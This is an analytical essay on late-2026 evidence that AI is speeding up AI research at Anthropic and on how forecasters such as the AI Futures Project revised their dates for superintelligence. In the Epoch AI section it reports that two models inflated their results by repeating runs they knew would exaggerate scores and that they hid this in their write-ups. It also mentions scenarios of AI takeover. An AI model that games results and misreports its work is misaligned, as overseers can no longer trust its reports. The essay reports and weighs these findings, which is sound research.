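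Models that Anthropic had not released contributed to this result, raising Anthropic's earlier published estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these newer models make it untenable to claim that there was one large jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz points out.

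The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading figure.

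Readers can't settle such questions themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this evidence could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and Anthropic's own forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

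METR disclosed reasons to treat its judgement with caution. Companies might give it less access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

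Anthropic had reached a similar figure. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The agreement supports METR's arithmetic but doesn't independently confirm the estimate, since METR used Anthropic's data.

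A factor of two also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

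The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. The timing was also awkward for Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry on 12 September to slow down improvements in its models, while METR was still at work.

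### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and called this guess substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast.

The 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, and METR thinks other causes were probably important when progress first sped up in late 2025. If the pace has stayed roughly constant since then, AI's contribution must have grown as those other causes faded. METR's reasons for thinking so are in the redacted evidence.

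The acceleration might instead have come from Anthropic training larger models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, considers whether that model used more compute than the trend would predict. If it did, progress in later models might slow again once compute returned to the trend. METR saw the internal figures and was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

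According to the post, the jump may also have been smaller than it looked, because Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks and so get higher scores than on Epoch AI's tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic about the intelligence explosion, reportedly used Claude Opus to convert the Mythos Preview score to the public scale. METR's access to internal records doesn't remove the problem of possible tuning, since the main published measure still comes from Anthropic's benchmarks.

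#### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from using more compute to train each model. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. If software had originally contributed two-thirds of progress, it would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5. Because AI's share of the credit is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

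Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments hasn't grown faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in software, or by a factor of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. The number of human researchers isn't growing any faster than before, so AI has to supply the extra labour. She thinks that after several months the speed-up in labour may be about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside the company.

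Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Such reports are weak support, because people are bad at judging how long work would have taken without a tool they now use all day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more objective figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If the true gain was below eight in the spring, reaching ten by October would require very fast improvement over the summer, but Cotra's figure also covers work other than programming.

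#### Compute for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the assumption about experimental compute. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they will have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Experimental compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause, so a company can train its final models at the usual scale while running far more experiments beforehand.

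In Cotra's calculation, labour alone would have to rise ninefold for software to improve three times as fast, but it would only have to triple if experimental compute tripled too.

Tadepalli concludes that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. Greenblatt's equation gives a rough idea of why. When labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives AI labour about 44%. Even if AI caused the rest indirectly, by making the extra experiments worth running, an intelligence explosion that depends on more experiments also depends on more chips, which a better model can't supply by itself. It would therefore be especially useful for outsiders to learn how fast Anthropic's experimental compute has grown.

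### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved.

The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

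Kavukcuoglu's statement may not contradict the October report. AI's contribution could be large and growing without raising the overall pace if it only made up for problems getting harder. The October finding is still evidence against the claim that automating parts of AI research is enough to make a company's models improve faster. Anthropic may have automated more of the work, or more important parts of it.

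In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers picked a recent paper that the models had not seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a good existing method and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each, and asked them to invent a better method without internet access.

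Neither model came close to the human result. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. On a generous assessment, this was 35% of the gain in the human paper. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the figures. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also made old ideas sound new. A company using such models for research would need people to check every result, which would offset part of the time saved.

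Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so their results could no longer show whether they would have invented the technique themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper, so carrying out a good idea was an obstacle as well as coming up with one.

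This result is compatible with METR's. An AI that can't complete a research project alone may still save a researcher most of a working day by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Epoch AI's test also covered only one project with one target, and the two models used were older than the unreleased ones Anthropic's staff were using by October. The test does show, however, that a system in which AI does all the research, as in the equations above, did not exist in the autumn of 2026.

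#### Tasks with clear answers

All the index scores behind METR's estimate come from well-specified tasks, where a computer or an examiner can tell whether an answer is right. Much of research involves decisions that have no answer key, such as which question deserves a month of work and when to abandon an idea.

Epoch AI has some direct evidence about how well index scores predict performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores of any models. If index scores rise twice as fast while performance on such work rises more slowly, the doubling overstates how much faster useful research ability is growing.

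Better tests may not come quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of their 20 November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching that point. Time horizons have a similar problem, because METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. Calibrating a test on month-long tasks would require skilled people to spend a month on each one. Without better tests, an apparent slowdown in the scores could mean only that the tests had too few difficult questions.

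### Does each improvement bring a larger one?

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson concludes from METR's findings that AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised, so he now expects full automation of AI research much sooner. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, and regards the findings as only moderate evidence that it would.

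He divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A link's strength is the percentage rise in its result for each 1% rise in its cause. When AI does all the research, growth speeds up if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. If they are 2, 0.55 and 0.86, the product is about 0.95 and growth slows down. If the first is 2.5 instead, the product is about 1.18 and growth speeds up. Fairly small errors in measuring any one link can therefore reverse the conclusion.

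Davidson changed his mind most about the link from better models to labour, because a moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large increase in useful work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published later in November, supports him. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which is extra training for an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

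Random assignment makes this better evidence than staff estimates, because the faster group didn't choose the newer model. But the study was a pilot with one task, and the goal was easy to measure. It compared two AI models, so the figure isn't directly comparable to Cotra's tenfold estimate, which compares researchers who use AI with researchers who don't.

How much extra labour adds to total research effort depends on compute. Some economists believe research needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, so faster growth in only one hardly helps. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest versions of this view, because labour seems to have doubled the pace while compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli's objection applies here too. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, the doubled pace doesn't show what labour could do without the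 extra compute.

Even if Davidson is right about the past year, compute could become a bottleneck later, and he has always considered this the most plausible form of the objection. A laboratory may begin with many experiments that need little compute and are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. Once AI has done those, the remaining ideas may need large training runs. Some new algorithms may also work only at a scale nobody has tried yet, so progress would depend on building bigger data centres. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

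Davidson also slightly raised his estimate of how much a given amount of research improves models, because part of the recent progress came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made AI easier to improve. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI sped up the research should raise this estimate further, because something else must explain why progress got faster. That reasoning assumes that the speed-up is real and that compute for experiments didn't cause it. If METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 is closest to the truth, there is almost no speed-up to explain.

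Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace of two periods, so it can't show whether the acceleration will compound. The figure would be the same whether progress sped up once in October 2025 and then held steady or has kept accelerating since. In Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves, two straight lines with a single change of slope predicted most measures better than a continuously accelerating curve.

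However, a steady pace would not prove that the feedback loop is weak. Cotra's argument about harder problems implies that AI would have to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If AI did all the research and compute were fixed, constant growth would mean that the three links multiplied to exactly 1. But people still direct the research at Anthropic, and its supply of compute is growing, so even a perfect measurement of the past year would not show what that product would be after full automation.

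Davidson concludes that it "could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration follows, and he doesn't think society could cope with that.

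## AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project, which made one of the largest changes, was already well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI could develop from unreliable assistants into superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the nineteen months after it was published, its two main forecasters moved their dates two to four years later, and then earlier again.

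Those two forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Lifland said in an interview on the research podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Theirs is about OpenBrain, an invented company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain's AI gradually takes over the company's research, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI eventually kills humanity, while in the other, people slow the work down and keep control.

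The title *AI 2027* refers to the year its authors thought superintelligence was most likely to arrive, though many readers took it as a prediction that it would arrive then. The most likely year is different from the median, the date by which a forecaster gives an even chance of arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 when it published. Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for later comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was.

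They had little doubt that the milestones would eventually arrive. In the same post, they list among their unchanged beliefs that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built".

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The scenario's dates come from two models. One forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that programs as well as a leading company's best engineer but thirty times faster, and cheaply enough to run thirty copies for every human researcher. The other, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), forecasts what follows. It assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that companies never increase the computing power used for training, then estimates how much faster software would improve at each later stage than with human researchers alone.

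| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | 80% range | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | assumed | | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times |

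Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the programming part of AI research about a hundred times faster, but research as a whole only about five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

AI 2027 starts with a guess at how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI. For the step from SAR to the superintelligent researcher, the median guess is 19 years. That work would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The pace rises from 25 to 250 times during the step, so the step takes about four months, which matches the dates in the table.

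The result depends on the 19-year figure, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. For the last step, their range was 2.4 years to a million years. Because these ranges are so wide, the range for superintelligence extends beyond 2100. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their forecast left at least a 10% chance that better software alone would not lead to superintelligence this century. The scenario follows one of the faster paths, and a reader cannot tell from the story itself how uncertain the authors were.

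### A curve that reaches infinity

The March 2027 date for the superhuman coder drew the most detailed criticism. One version of the model started from METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025 and doubling every four and a half months. The forecasters then had to choose how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

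Lifland gave a 45% chance that the growth would be faster than exponential. In that case, each doubling in the model took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 45 months. The table shows how long each threshold takes to reach, counting working time and excluding any further speed-up from AI doing research.

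| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is eighty times as long as Jurkovic's. Choosing it instead adds more than two years to the forecast if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months if doubling times shrink.

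In June 2025 the writer titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that the choice of curve almost guarantees an early date, because the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. Someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Measurements of today's AI can therefore give the forecast little support, since it hardly responds to how capable AI is today.

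Titotal also fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's eleven data points, and both matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months by then. Yakovenko's two population curves had the same problem of similar fits giving very different forecasts.

Another objection was that even the supposedly exponential version grew faster than exponentially, because the model added a speed-up from AI research to every curve. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated the benefit from AI tools over that period at 3% to 30%.

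Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed, among other things, that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of their model. But they defended the curve, arguing that going from hundred-year projects to thousand-year projects seems easier than going from one-day projects to ten-day projects. They also argued that if AI eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, no finite horizon will describe it, so the trend must bend upwards at some point.

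That argument gives a reason to expect an upward bend but doesn't establish when it will come, and the forecast date depends on that timing. Even a very capable AI is not certain to reach an infinite horizon, because METR counts the share of tasks completed, and both people and machines fail more often at longer ones. Epoch AI's later comparison of curves also favoured a single change to a faster exponential over continuing acceleration. Lifland accepted that without the upward bend, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though he still put the chance above 10%.

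They also argued that theirs was the least bad model available and that any forecast of AGI needs guesses about things nobody has measured. This is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it also means that the simulations mostly worked out the consequences of the forecasters' guesses, so the date should be trusted about as much as those guesses.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old models with one that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. With Lifland's typical settings, this larger correction moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

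Only a small part of those five years came from news about AI. About two came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model contained a bug that made the speed-up arrive too early and an assumption, unnoticed by its authors, that software never gets harder to improve. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs added the last year.

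The new model's main milestone was the *Automated Coder*, reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require thirtyfold speed. The definition of SAR also became easier to meet. In 2025 it required thirty times the speed of the best human researcher and thirty times as many copies, but now the AI only has to make human researchers unnecessary. Some of the difference between the old and new dates therefore comes from easier milestones.

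After the Automated Coder, the model focuses on *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In the median case, better taste alone did not cause an intelligence explosion, because each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. In the old model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that even full automation of coding would come after 2085.

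The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one, because the model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

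By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a method that didn't depend on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolated *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's best guess was that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

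The method is easy to follow, but its starting point, the present uplift from AI, is uncertain. In a METR study, programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, and METR thought this range was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

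| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

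Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in about March 2028.

### The update of 10 November 2026

METR thought that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. That is close to 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is AI's share of a doubling if AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects. The other causes then account for a factor of about 1.15.

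METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, which by the same calculation would make AI's part 1.2 or 2.4. If AI labour caused only 44% of a doubling, as the rough calculation based on Tadepalli's objection suggests, AI's part would be less than 1.4.

A speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, the group's own model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

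When something so unlikely seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose somebody who trusts the model gives a 4% chance that the true speed-up is 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is 1.3. METR's method is imprecise, so suppose its result was five times as likely if the true speed-up is 1.7 as it was if the true speed-up is 1.3. The chance of 1.7 then rises from 4% to about 17%. For the two speed-ups to end up equally probable, the result would have to be 24 times as likely under 1.7 as under 1.3.

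Lifland and colleagues had good reason not to trust their model too much, since they had found serious mistakes in the one it replaced. But their case shows why a surprising measurement shouldn't simply replace a forecast. They tried to find out what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so they changed their dates before they knew why the old ones were wrong.

### Six methods and their dates

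They forecast SAR in several ways. Most of the methods are simple extrapolations, and one reuses the full model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that is automated | late 2027 |
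| Tom Davidson's simple model | some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

For the earliest date, the forecasters ran their model many times with different settings and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Such runs were rare. In most of them, AI already had better research taste than in the simpler extrapolation, typically matching that of a median human researcher. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR came noticeably later, because the runs selected on the November figure alone had typically been below 1.2 in May and so were growing faster.

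Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is the main point in dispute. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research by August, up from less than 1% in February. Extrapolating this steep trend is also risky, because companies may automate the easiest work first, and SAR requires automating the hardest.

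Five of the six methods agree on 2027, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several of them depend on information from Anthropic. METR's report, the largest single influence on the new forecasts, relied on Anthropic's data. The figures for automated research also come from Anthropic, and the uplift figures rely on what staff say about their own work. If people at Anthropic overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will give dates that are too early. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence had a similar weakness, because most of them depended on better hardware.

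Relying on one company is less of a problem for forecasting SAR than for forecasting the whole industry, because SAR arrives as soon as one company has it. Google DeepMind's finding of no overall acceleration in October is therefore compatible with SAR at Anthropic in 2027.

Lifland's change of mind was the most striking. In August he gave even odds that coding alone would be fully automated by January 2030. In November he thought all AI research would probably be automated in 2027. His earlier forecast had not ruled this out. It gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. When a forecast is spread over so many decades, moderately strong evidence can move its median by years. Readers who see only the median will overestimate how much the forecaster knows and be surprised each time it moves.

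Mowshowitz thought that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster pace for months, so METR's report should not have been such a surprise. If he is right, the size of the November change reflects both what METR found and how much forecasters had discounted the companies' statements.

### From research to every other kind of work

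The group was less sure about TED-AI, giving it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report provides no evidence about this step, because METR measured the automation of AI research. People who expect TED-AI to take much longer usually accept that AI research may soon be automated, but think progress in other fields will then have to wait for data from those fields. The report gives them no reason to change this view.

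The AI Futures Project models TED-AI as one more stage of AI research and describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The lower end of the project's range therefore seems easier to defend than the upper end. Even if SAR had an 80% chance of arriving in 2027, TED-AI would have to follow within the year in more than four out of five of those cases to have a 65% chance of arriving in 2027.

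The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Tadepalli about the need for outside data. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November he expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI.

Patel bases his argument on mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that AI is much better at proving things than at asking important questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mostly want whatever makes a model better, even if nobody knows why it works. A system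 that keeps combining existing ideas could therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in print.

It is easier to see which ideas belong together after somebody has combined them. Epoch AI's October test gave two models this kind of problem, and neither found a training method close to the human one. Checking ideas is also more expensive in AI research than in mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof at little cost, while a new training method may need a large training run.

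In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel takes up readers' complaints, including one from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but he expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to fix this by making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

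Another reader, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures are broad, but the models with the highest ECI scores still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so a model can improve faster on general measures than at real jobs.

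Patel and a student at Princeton compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and from text that AI had written. Human AI researchers can do both without experts in other fields, so Patel concludes that automated researchers could too. The study supports his conclusion for pre-training, but it provides much less evidence about skills that people rarely write down, such as handling a difficult client, where Tadepalli's bottleneck would be most likely to appear.

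### Other forecasts from the same weeks

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once wrote one of the best-known arguments that AI would take off slowly. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The warning doesn't mean that Christiano thinks a takeover within a year is likely.

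Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He advises people to prepare both for the crucial events happening in 2027 and for their not happening then, because a plan that works in only one of those cases is fragile.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has changed his forecast the least. According to the AI Futures Project, since 2001 he has given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028, using the same kind of argument from the brain's computing power as Kurzweil. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he provisionally gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Minimal AGI is an easier target than TED-AI, so his figure doesn't mean he expects faster progress than the AI Futures Project does.

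In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations can change how they work. They reject the choice between a world remade by superintelligence and business as usual. Their view is compatible with a forecast of SAR in 2027, since a company may automate its own research long before hospitals or courts reorganise. The two views conflict over TED-AI only if AI needs to learn from those institutions to become good at their work.

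### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

The AI Futures Project's dates all depend on an assumption about how fast AI is developed. In August, Lifland and colleagues said they were forecasting what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. In November they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". These conditions differ slightly, because a company that spent three extra months on safety tests would not be going as fast as possible, but few people would call that a substantial slowdown.

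The authors hope the condition will not be met. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a SAR safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. They want the whole industry to pause and an international agreement to follow. In 1960, von Foerster and his co-authors similarly published a date for infinite population growth together with a proposal for preventing it.

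The arrival date is therefore partly a choice. Suppose SAR would otherwise come in September 2027. If companies worked at half speed from the start of that year, the remaining nine months of progress would take eighteen, and SAR would come in the middle of 2028. A complete one-year pause would likewise only delay SAR, to September 2028.

AI Futures Project quotes Kokotajlo as suspecting that if SAR arrives later, progress after it will be extremely fast, because companies will have far more computing power by then. A pause that stopped research but allowed new data centres could therefore make the next stage more abrupt, but a pause that also limited chips would not.

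The condition also makes the forecast harder to check. If 2027 ends without SAR and nobody has slowed down, the forecast will have done badly. But if companies delay some models for safety reasons, the forecast's authors and their critics may disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial. The authors could avoid much of that argument by defining "substantial" in advance and publishing a second probability that accounts for the chance of a slowdown.

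That second probability would be harder to estimate, because whether SAR arrives in 2027 depends on politics and culture as well as technology, and nobody has a trend line for government decisions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that the field's best forecasters have a much weaker record on those subjects. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture.

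## How forecasts made since 2022 have scored

Many forecasts of test scores, company revenues and mathematical discoveries can now be checked, and most of those were too cautious. By contrast, many of the best-known dates predicted for human-level AI have passed without it. Nobody can yet check the AI Futures Project's dates for 2027, or anyone's date for superintelligence.

### Scoring a probability

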